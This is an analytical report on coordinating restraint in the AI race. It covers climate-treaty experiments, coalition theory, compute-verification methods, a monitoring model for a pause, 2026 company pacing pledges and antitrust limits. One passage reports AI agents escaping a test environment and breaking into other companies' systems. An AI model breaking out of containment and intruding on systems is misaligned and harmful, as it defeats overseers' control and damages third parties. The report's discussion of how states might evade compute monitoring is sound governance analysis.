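### Groups that knew where the danger lay

In the two-developer example, p was given. In practice, developers choose how far to go, and the risk depends on how close they are to a danger point. Climate negotiators have a similar problem with tipping points, levels of warming beyond which an ice sheet, for example, might collapse.

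Barrett (2013) showed that a treaty can easily coordinate countries if they know exactly where such a threshold lies and avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Each country knows that if it does less than its share, the group will cross the threshold. The resulting damage is the punishment, so no country has to convince the others that it would carry out a threat that would also hurt itself.

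Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this on 500 students in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each group member, but if the group contributed too few, every player lost €15. Players announced a nonbinding group target and a nonbinding pledge of their own, then contributed in private.

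In one version, the players knew that the group needed 150 chips. In the others, they knew only a range, and a computerised wheel picked the number afterwards. There were ten groups for each version:

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
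| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the 145–155 version, the other six groups each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. In the three versions with wider ranges, 29 of the 30 groups had no chance, and the remaining group reduced its risk by only 7%.

Barrett and Dannenberg had predicted a sharp break. Suppose the group is about to contribute enough to be completely safe, and one player considers keeping an expensive chip. That saves €1 but loses a €0.05 return, for a net gain of €0.95. It also raises the chance of losing €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chance rises by 10 percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average, so the player contributes. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so the player keeps the chip. The break comes at a width of 15 ÷ 0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

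These groups played only once and faced the same uncertainty throughout. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people played over ten rounds in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and lost 90% of whatever they had left if the group contributed too little. Some groups knew from the start that they needed $120. Others knew only that the figure lay between $0 and $240, and some of these received a warning halfway through that narrowed the range.

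A warning that the figure lay between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably. A warning that it lay between $84 and $156 did not help. Students playing for small sums are a poor stand-in for governments, but results from two quite different games indicate that people need to know the danger point fairly precisely before they act on it.

### An unknown danger point for AI

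Nobody knows how much computing power would produce a system that humans could not control, and the amount changes as algorithms improve. The thresholds in existing laws and treaty proposals are not estimates of the level at which catastrophe becomes likely.

In the experiments, ten people's contributions added up towards a shared line, whereas one AI developer could cross the line alone. To see how uncertainty matters in that case, suppose the two developers know that the danger point lies somewhere between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP, a range of about ten doublings, each equally likely to contain it. If one more doubling is enough to win the race, a developer that takes it alone runs a 10% risk of reaching the danger point. Racing is then worth 0.9, restraint is worth 0.5, and the two developers are in a prisoner's dilemma.

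If the two sides could narrow the range to a single doubling, the next step would certainly cause catastrophe, and neither would take it. The cut-off of p = 0.5 corresponds to a range of two doublings. Better measurement could therefore turn a free-rider problem into an assurance problem, or remove the problem, without changing anyone's values.

If each developer matches the other's doubling, neither keeps its lead and both face the same choice again. The risk from the next doubling rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 9, then 1 in 8, and reaches 1 in 2 only when two doublings remain. By then the developers will have accepted eight steps that each looked worthwhile but together carried an 80% chance of catastrophe.

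A larger potential loss strengthens the incentive for restraint. If the loss in Barrett and Dannenberg's game were €1,500 instead of €15, the range of uncertainty at which selfish players start holding back chips would rise from 15.8 chips to nearly 1,600, so even the widest range would give them no reason to do so. A government that took human extinction seriously might therefore accept a limit despite enormous uncertainty about where the danger lay. The two-developer example doesn't allow for this, because it treats catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. Which model is more realistic depends on how bad governments think defeat by a rival would be.

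Accidents can serve as warnings. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two other companies' systems. Axios reported that Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its own training. The incident made the danger more vivid but gave little indication of how much more compute would produce a system that nobody could stop. Judging by Hurlstone and colleagues' results, a warning that vague may not be enough to sustain a pact.

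### Uncertainty and the size of the coalition

Uncertainty about the value of restraint can also change how many parties sign. Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, uses the simple game in which each country either cuts its emissions or doesn't. In that game, the stable number of members is the cost of a cut divided by its benefit to one country, rounded up.

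Suppose a cut costs 1 and its benefit to each country is either 0.45 or 0.16, with equal probability. If countries know which it is before they join, three sign in the first case and seven in the second, an average of five. If they never find out, they act on the average benefit of 0.305, and four sign. Kolstad shows that such uncertainty generally shrinks the coalition, apart from small rounding differences.

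If countries join first and learn the benefit of cuts before they act, only three sign. A coalition of seven fails because a member that left could still enjoy the others' cuts whenever the benefit turned out to be high. The remaining six would stop cutting only if it turned out to be low. But if a high benefit has just a one-in-ten chance, a member that left could seldom free-ride, so a coalition of seven is stable, as is one of three. Without learning, the stable coalition would have six members.

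Scholefield and colleagues' conditional AI treaty has this structure, because states would join first and learn from later audits whether they had to pause. A state that expected the others to stop when the danger became clear might prefer to stay out. But Kolstad's game assumes that states' cuts add together. If a system built by a state outside the treaty could cause the catastrophe, the others' restraint would not protect that state, so staying out would be less attractive.

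Uncertainty about who will gain can have the opposite effect. Kolstad discusses political scientist Oran Young's argument that countries agree more easily on fair rules when they don't know how the rules will affect them. Similarly, in the race models, the race is safest when no team knows even its own strength. But the United States and China now both know roughly who leads and who has the chips.

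## Compliance when cheating is hard to detect

The coalition models predict who will sign an agreement but assume that every signatory complies. In *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, McEvoy and Stranlund (2006) find the name "self-enforcing" misleading because the stability test covers only joining and leaving, not whether signatories comply.

Barrett thought the omission was harmless. He argued that a treaty that can keep countries from leaving can also enforce compliance "free of charge". In the earlier example, where a cut costs 4 and gives each of ten countries a benefit of 1, four countries sign and just break even. If one of them kept polluting and the other three noticed, they would stop cutting and the cheater would gain nothing. If they didn't notice, the cheater would save 4 and lose only 1. So Barrett's argument works only when members can see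 what the others do, as McEvoy and Stranlund reply.

### Why hidden emissions matter less than hidden compute

Members can see a good deal about each other's carbon dioxide emissions. Most of these emissions come from coal, oil and gas, which companies trade, ship and pay tax on. Governments estimate their emissions by multiplying the amount of each fuel burned by its carbon content, and outsiders can compare the results with trade and production statistics. Satellites can detect the plumes of large power plants. The figures still contain large errors. In 2015, China raised its official figures for past coal use, by as much as 17% for some years.

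Such errors are tolerable because the harm builds up slowly. Each trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. A country that hid 1% of the world's annual emissions for five years would add about a thousandth of a degree.

Cheating on the Montreal Protocol went on for about six years before anyone proved it. In 2018, scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. Other researchers traced much of the rise to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. The delay to the ozone layer's recovery was probably small.

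A training run leaves no trace in the atmosphere. From outside, a data centre training a forbidden model can look just like one serving customers, and the finished model is a file that fits on a few disks. The other parties also couldn't wait six years for proof, because with China only about seven months behind, a year of hidden work could change who leads. Countries have more reason to hide an AI project than to hide emissions, since it might win them the race rather than just save them some money.

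### Paying for inspectors

McEvoy and Stranlund drop the assumption that members comply automatically. In their model, members pay an independent agency to audit them at random and fine any it catches cheating. In the ten-country example, a member gains 3 by cheating, so the chance of an audit multiplied by the fine has to be at least 3. With a fine of 6, the agency must audit half the members.

If inspection costs each member x, a coalition of s countries leaves each member with s − 4 − x. It goes ahead only if s is at least 4 + x:

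| Inspection cost per member | Countries that sign | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 |
| More than 6 | 0 | 0 |

Costly inspection makes the coalition larger, because members need more emissions cuts from one another to make up for the cost. The extra cuts also make the environment cleaner. McEvoy and Stranlund find that total welfare can rise too if enough countries share the problem, but that costly inspection rules out some agreements altogether. Inaccurate inspections make the coalition larger still and rule out more agreements.

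Real people did not behave this way. McEvoy, Murphy and colleagues (2008), in *The Problem of Maintaining Compliance within Stable Coalitions*, put students in groups of ten and let them form coalitions to supply a public good:

| Version | Signers needed | Coalitions that formed | Average supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost, cheating impossible | 3 | 96% | 4.1 units |
| High cost, cheating impossible | 6 | 62% | 3.8 units |
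| Costly inspection, cheating possible | 6 | 54% | 2.5 units |

In the last version, 32% of members cheated, although cheating gained them only 4 and carried an expected fine of 4.8. Requiring all ten to sign didn't reduce the rate of cheating, but coalitions formed more often and supplied significantly more. This gives some support to a strict minimum participation rule, at least among students playing for about $23 each.

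The theoretical gain in membership also requires outsiders who can join and share the burden. A pact between the United States and China would have none, because no third state has a comparable AI industry. Costly inspection can then only reduce what each country gains from the pact, and if it costs too much, they will not sign.

### What inspectors could check

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job into three tasks. Inspectors have to track every new AI chip into a monitored site, find the chips that already exist outside such sites, and make sure that monitored chips do nothing forbidden. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, review the tools and estimate how long each would take to prepare. Their estimates date from November 2024 and assume strong political support:

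| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspecting chip factories and tracking shipments | New chips that go missing | Technically feasible now | Chips already sold |
| Chip registry and on-site counts | Chips that enter or leave a declared site | Under a year | Undeclared sites |
| Satellite images and power data | Undeclared data centres | In use | Small sites, and what the chips are doing |
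| Re-running declared training | False accounts of what chips did | Years of work | Needs access to code |
| Chips that report their location | Chips moved from their registered site | 2–4 years | A stolen key can fake the location |
| Tamper-proof monitoring hardware | Forbidden uses of a chip | 2–3 years for an add-on device | Flaws planted by its designers |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Almost any violation | Long precedent | Small projects employ few people |

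Production is the easiest stage to watch. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden factory for frontier AI chips is infeasible today and will probably remain so for some years.

Existing chips are harder to track than new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the sites of only 15%. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That is close to the number Anthropic had at the end of 2025, although nobody suggests that one party holds them all. If the parties track every new chip, the number of hidden chips stops growing,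 and inspectors have to find them only once, when the agreement starts.

At declared sites, inspectors can count chips and install cameras and controls at the exits. A company pact could also place evaluators inside each signatory. None of these measures shows what the chips are computing. To check that, a data centre could log its work, and inspectors could repeat randomly chosen parts to see whether the results match. They would then add up the verified hours and check that the remaining hours were too few for a forbidden run. Both sides would need to trust the data centre that repeats the work, which Scher and Thiergart think would be hard to achieve.

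Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a cruder method. Chips training a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, far more than they need to answer a user's question in text. Inspectors could group chips into pods of, say, 128, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones to everything else. The pods could still serve text models but could not efficiently join a large training run. Existing equipment would need only minor changes, and inspectors would not need to see any code. However, the slow links might also prevent permitted work with images and video, and new training methods might need less data traffic.

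Hardware could eventually replace some inspectors. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed case, record or restrict what the chip does, and disable it if anyone opened the case. A government would have to trust that a rival had not built a secret way around the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc supply its own processor, so that the chip works only when both processors agree. They also suggest examining one in every thousand finished devices in detail. If someone slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%.

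Hardware that blocks forbidden work also changes what happens if a pact fails. Aarne and Petrie note that when inspectors only watch, both sides still have many unrestricted chips and can start racing immediately. Hardware restrictions prevent this, but a country that found a way around them could pull ahead while its rival's chips remained locked.

Inspectors can combine several methods. *Verifying International Agreements on AI (2025)* sets out six layers of verification, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some that depend on personnel. Anyone cheating would have to get past every layer in use.

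Members can also reduce what they would gain from cheating. Harstad and co-authors model a climate treaty with imperfect monitoring, in which members deliberately overinvest in clean technology so that the treaty can rely less on long, damaging punishments. The nearest equivalent for AI would be chips that can run models for customers but are very inefficient at training them. Scher and Thiergart think work on such chips needs to begin early.

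### Smaller sites and cheaper violations

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four below that size. The table combines their descriptions with the time each site would need for two sizes of training run, at 40% of the chips' peak speed:

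| H100 equivalents | Appearance from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1,000 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 1 month | 10 months |
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 8 years |

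Higher compute limits are much easier to check. MIRI's draft agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which a site that looks like part of a hospital could reach in a month. DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ FLOP, and a site with 10,000 chips, about the smallest that satellites reliably find, could repeat that run in a month. The same site would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit in two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review.

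Electricity records are of limited help in detecting cheating. A site with 10,000 H100s draws a large, steady load, but so do aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. Millions of ordinary commercial customers each draw about as much power as a site with 100 H100s.

These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide computing sites. If a government is hiding them, Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The government could also spread one training run over many small sites, although slow connections between them would make it less efficient.

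The compute needed for a violation is also falling. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A dangerous capability that now takes 100,000 H100s running for a month to train would take fewer than 10,000 in just over two years, and about 3,700 after three. The parties could lower the legal limit to keep up, but they would then have to find smaller sites among a far larger number of ordinary buildings.

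Koopmanschap and Barten call the point at which a method stops working its "enforcement breaking point", and they expect the search for hidden sites to reach it first. The size of the violation matters much less for tracking new chips and watching known ones, because inspectors follow each chip individually. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, so legal or political obstacles could stop inspectors sooner.

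### How much monitoring a pause needs

Inspectors can deter cheating without catching every violation, as long as they catch enough of them, soon enough, that cheating is not worth the risk. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, works out how much monitoring that takes and whether governments would pay for it. The race models described earlier leave monitoring out.

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers a leading country and a follower that agree to stop making AI more capable for 36 months while continuing safety research. Either could carry on in secret. The other then has a response window of w months to find out and restart its own programme before the secret advance becomes decisive. Each country can end up with one of four payoffs:

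- C, if both pause
- T, if it advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time
- R, if both race
- S, if it goes on waiting while the rival advances

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country and control over AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. So:

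C = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5

T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2

R = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0

S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

A country that discovers cheating gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it keeps waiting, so its threat to restart is credible, unlike the threats to dissolve a climate treaty that Barrett criticised.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, measured as the average number of findings a month while a secret advance is under way. The chance of at least one finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat gets R if the other country finds out in time and T if it doesn't, so compliance pays at least as well as cheating when

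C ≥ e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Solving for m gives the minimum that deters cheating:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R))

The symbol ξ measures how tempting a secret advance is and here equals ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. The required chance of timely detection is only 32%. At that level, cheating has a 68% chance of yielding 3.2 and a 32% chance of yielding 1.0, which averages 2.5, the same as complying. Three independent detection methods, each with a 12% chance of success, would be enough.

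Each country also has to be willing to pay. If each unit of monitoring costs it η, it will sign only if C − ηm is at least R, which sets a maximum:

m ≤ (C − R)/η

Gan sets η at 27, so neither country will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.056, findings a month. The minimum is at or below this maximum only if the response window is at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89, months, which Gan calls the critical window.

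### Why the response window shrinks

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret, so the leader's window is comfortably long. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes that their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later has more chips to work with and reaches the frozen frontier sooner, even though the visible gap between the countries has not changed:

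| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the pact is barely worthwhile at month 18 and no longer is at month 24. It stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, when a secret project could no longer catch up before the scheduled end of the pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, neither country would sign.

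How long cooperation lasts also depends on how quickly the leader can react. If the leader needed one month to restart after finding a violation, cooperation would last only until month 14.8, and with a two-month delay, only until month 10.9. An agreement that also required the follower to match the leader's safety research, with verification, could last until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both sides.

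The window shrinks because compute grows. If a pact froze the total stock of chips as well as capability research, a late cheater would have no more to work with than an early one, which is a reason to cap the stock rather than limit only training runs. The cap would not help if permitted safety research also produced better algorithms that a secret project could use.

### A paused leader's lead

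In Gan's model, a follower that starts six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that stops. The follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. As it closes the gap, it has less left to learn from the leader, so its final progress depends almost entirely on its own research.

Let u be the ratio of borrowed progress to own progress at the moment the leader stops. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed and learning closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, catching up takes longer than the original lead by a factor of

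(1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u

If the follower borrows four-fifths of its progress, u is 4 and the factor is 2, so China's average lag of seven months would give a paused United States about 14 months. If it borrows half, u is 1 and the factor is 1.4, which gives less than ten months.

Nobody has measured what share of its progress the follower borrows. Gan starts from AI Futures Project's judgement that catching up would take 12 months, and calculates that the follower must be borrowing 81% of its progress at first. The 81% therefore follows from the 12-month judgement and is not separate evidence for it.

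How long the pact lasts depends heavily on this number. If the follower borrowed only 41%, it would catch up in 7.6 months and cooperation would end at month 2.5. If it borrowed nothing, it would catch up in six months, which is less than the critical window, and no pact could start at the assumed monitoring cost. Export controls and tighter security at the leader's laboratories would lengthen the catch-up time, but it would shorten if the follower learned to manage without the leader.

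### How far to trust the dates

The dates come from assumed payoffs, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. The assumed risks are also much lower than those in Gan's simulation of AI development, where racing from the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. With the simulated risks, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible and no amount of monitoring could deter the follower. Safety research during the pause makes the threat credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. Governments that fear a race more may therefore find it harder to enforce a pause.

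In the model, being overtaken is also decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the frozen leader, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the most advanced stage of AI first. Being overtaken is dangerous only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a military crisis.

A 32% chance of detection makes cheating no better than compliance for a government that calculates as the model assumes, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time. The students McEvoy and colleagues studied often cheated even when they didn't stand to gain from it. To keep the chance of a successful breakout to 5%, the leader would need nearly eight times as much monitoring at the start, which would cost more than four times what either country gains from the pact.

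The leader might cheat too. Gan fixes the follower's response window at 12 months, but if the leader's secret projects also speed up as compute grows, cooperation could end at month 12.4. The model omits false alarms and any third country or private company that could break away. As in a stag hunt, racing remains an equilibrium even after both have signed.

Gan's framework is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting how long a treaty would last. It also makes Aarne and Petrie's stability condition more concrete, because fast detection keeps the first cheater's chance of winning close to even.

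### Inspection can expose secrets

Gan counts the resources that monitoring uses but leaves out what inspectors might learn. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is the main obstacle to arms control. A state has to reveal enough to prove its compliance, but the same information can help a rival attack or overtake it. They find this problem in the arms races between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

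The problem is severe in AI. An inspector who reads training code may learn the methods that give a developer its lead, and a copied model gives a rival most of the benefit of the original work. Scher and Thiergart think governments could come to guard such code as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons. Even counting chips reveals their locations to a rival, which would help it plan sabotage.

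Suppose that in Gan's example, letting inspectors in costs each country 0.3, a fifth of its gain from cooperation, whether or not anyone cheats. Each country will then pay for at most 1.2/27, or 0.044, findings a month. The critical window rises to 8.6 months, and cooperation ends at about month 12 instead of month 18.9. If the cost is above 0.64, neither country signs.

Some methods reveal much less than others. Limiting pods to slow links requires no access to code, and a trusted data centre could report only whether a declared run was genuine. Secure hardware could confirm that a chip had followed the rules without showing what it computed. But most of the methods that protect secrets best need more development. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, so a pact that started soon would have to rely on more intrusive inspections.

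Allies would find such inspections easier to accept, because they have less reason to fear what the others learn. That favours starting with a group of allies, but the American government worries far more about secret work in China than in Britain or Japan. Inspections between the United States and China would be the most useful to both countries, but also the riskiest for them to accept.

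## Companies as signatories

Companies can act before the United States and China agree on inspections. In the second half of 2026, the heads of the leading American developers said publicly that AI should advance more carefully, and two of the companies postponed work on their next models. None has accepted a compute limit, and competition law may forbid them from agreeing on one among themselves.

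### What the companies promised in 2026

The signers of the July statement, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but the statement was not binding. It asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for pacing. It did not ask any company to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

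On 12 September Amodei went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a more capable version of the agents that escaped from OpenAI in July could have done catastrophic damage. He thought that an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
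2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would admit such evaluators too, in a post quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also publicly agreed with the proposals that day. Three days later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

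On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models, have an internal team test that monitoring, hire an independent auditor, and have a board committee oversee the other three layers. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

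*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a "speed limit", and a rule against letting capabilities outrun safeguards. Under the speed limit, a company that built a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also postponed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training) by at least six weeks.

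Hours later, Altman and OpenAI president Greg Brockman wrote that OpenAI had taken a similar step with its next flagship model (Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

| Date in 2026 | Who made a commitment | To do what | Effect on compute |
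|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Nobody | – | None |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI | Admit evaluators with employee-like access | None |
| 29 September | Six companies | Set up four layers of checks and meet about standards | None |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Wait 14 days before a new model helps to build the next | Restricts one use of one model |
| 30 November | Anthropic, and OpenAI in a similar way | Start the next large pretraining run late | Postpones one run |

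The postponements come closest to a compute limit, but they have little effect if research continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, although he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. This fits Denain and Wu's finding that final training runs account for only a small part of a developer's research spending.

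Waiting periods delay automation more if they apply to every new model. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, estimates that the 14-day version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. The 60-to-90-day version would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. He is very uncertain about these figures. He would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, whereas Amodei wants the law to regulate models based on what they can do.

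Even companies that wanted a binding agreement would have to decide what to put in it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means or how to implement it. Unless a promise to "pace the frontier" includes a number, nobody can show that a company has broken it.

### What a company would gain by leaving

If the five largest American developers agreed on a compute limit, the stability test, which economists first applied to cartels, would fit them well. A company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals. If all five slow down together, each can save money on research without falling behind the others, so the pact might be profitable even for a company that cares nothing about safety. That makes the pact easier to keep, but it also makes it look more like a cartel.

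As a rough illustration, suppose each company earns 12 a month when all five race and 18 when all hold back. A company that races alone earns 32, because it takes customers from the rest. If one company secretly leaves the pact, it earns an extra 14 a month until the others find out and start racing again. From then on it earns 12 a month, 6 less than under the pact.

A company gains by leaving a one-year pact if the others take more than 3.6 months to respond, and by leaving a six-week pact if they take more than 13 days. A short pact is more fragile because a company that breaks it has less future cooperation to lose.

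The payoffs are invented, and they leave out two factors. Companies that fear a catastrophe have a further reason to stay. But a company that leaves may keep its head start after the others resume, which makes leaving more attractive.

The threat to resume racing is believable, since a company that kept holding back would keep losing customers. It is also crude, because carrying it out ends the pact for everyone. Penalties aimed only at the company that left are harder to arrange. For example, SpaceXAI could stop renting data centres to Anthropic, but doing so would break a contract and lose it billions in rent. If several companies jointly refused to deal with a former member, they could violate competition law.

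Amodei relies more on reputation. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could well spread measures that demand little of a company, such as admitting evaluators, but it is unlikely to stop a company that expects to win the whole market by leaving the coalition.

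Some rivals may never join. Based on Epoch AI's estimates, the four companies whose leaders spoke up on 12 September had about 84% of the compute that the five largest American developers were using at the end of 2025, and Meta had the rest. Meta signed the White House accord, but it would be the only one of the five still racing if the other four agreed to slow down without it.

Chinese developers, who are about seven months behind, would also be outside the agreement. If they kept up their pace, a delay of three and a half to five months would use up at least half of that lead. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer is that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back, such as export controls.

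### What investors would accept

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei published his first essay. Karpf, a critic of the industry, pointed out in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Shareholders who buy shares for a company's growth are likely to resist a limit on that growth, and Anthropic had been telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion.

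Investors' first reaction was mild. A week before the November essay, Anthropic's shares had fallen below their offering price of $83. On the morning Amodei announced the delay and the waiting period, they rose about 8% to $98.85, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have agreed with Lifland that the delay would cost the company very little. A year-long limit on research would be a much better test of their patience.

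### Evaluators inside the companies

Without inspection, rivals might not learn that a company had broken a pact until it released a new model, months after training began. That would be far too late in the six-week example. An evaluator with an employee's access could see the training run start, which is why Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment to pacing.

One investigation already shows some of what evaluators can find. METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems, spent several months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It reported in November that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

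That same week, Anthropic stated in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling in the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation and was giving her own opinion. Outside access can therefore produce evidence that a company is further along than it has said. The filing is also a useful check, because a company that misleads investors can face lawsuits.

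Anthropic redacted part of METR's report before publication. If a pact allowed similar redactions, the company under inspection would decide how much its rivals learned about its compliance. The evaluators could instead report directly to the other members, saying only whether the company had kept to the limit. That would protect trade secrets and be faster than waiting for a full investigation.

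Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's more basic objection is that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR can publish a finding or end the arrangement, but it cannot fine Anthropic or stop a training run. Amodei's November proposal would partly meet this objection, but only if Congress passed it. It would make embedded evaluators compulsory and let the government block training or release when the risk was unacceptable.

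### Why an agreement may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law since 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. People harmed by such an agreement can sue for three times their losses. Price-fixing is illegal whatever the reason. For most other agreements, courts weigh the harm to competition against any benefit to it.

A safety rationale may not protect companies from an antitrust claim. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer, arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that defence, ruling that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is harmful. Agreements about technology can also lead to lawsuits. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers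 for agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and they settled.

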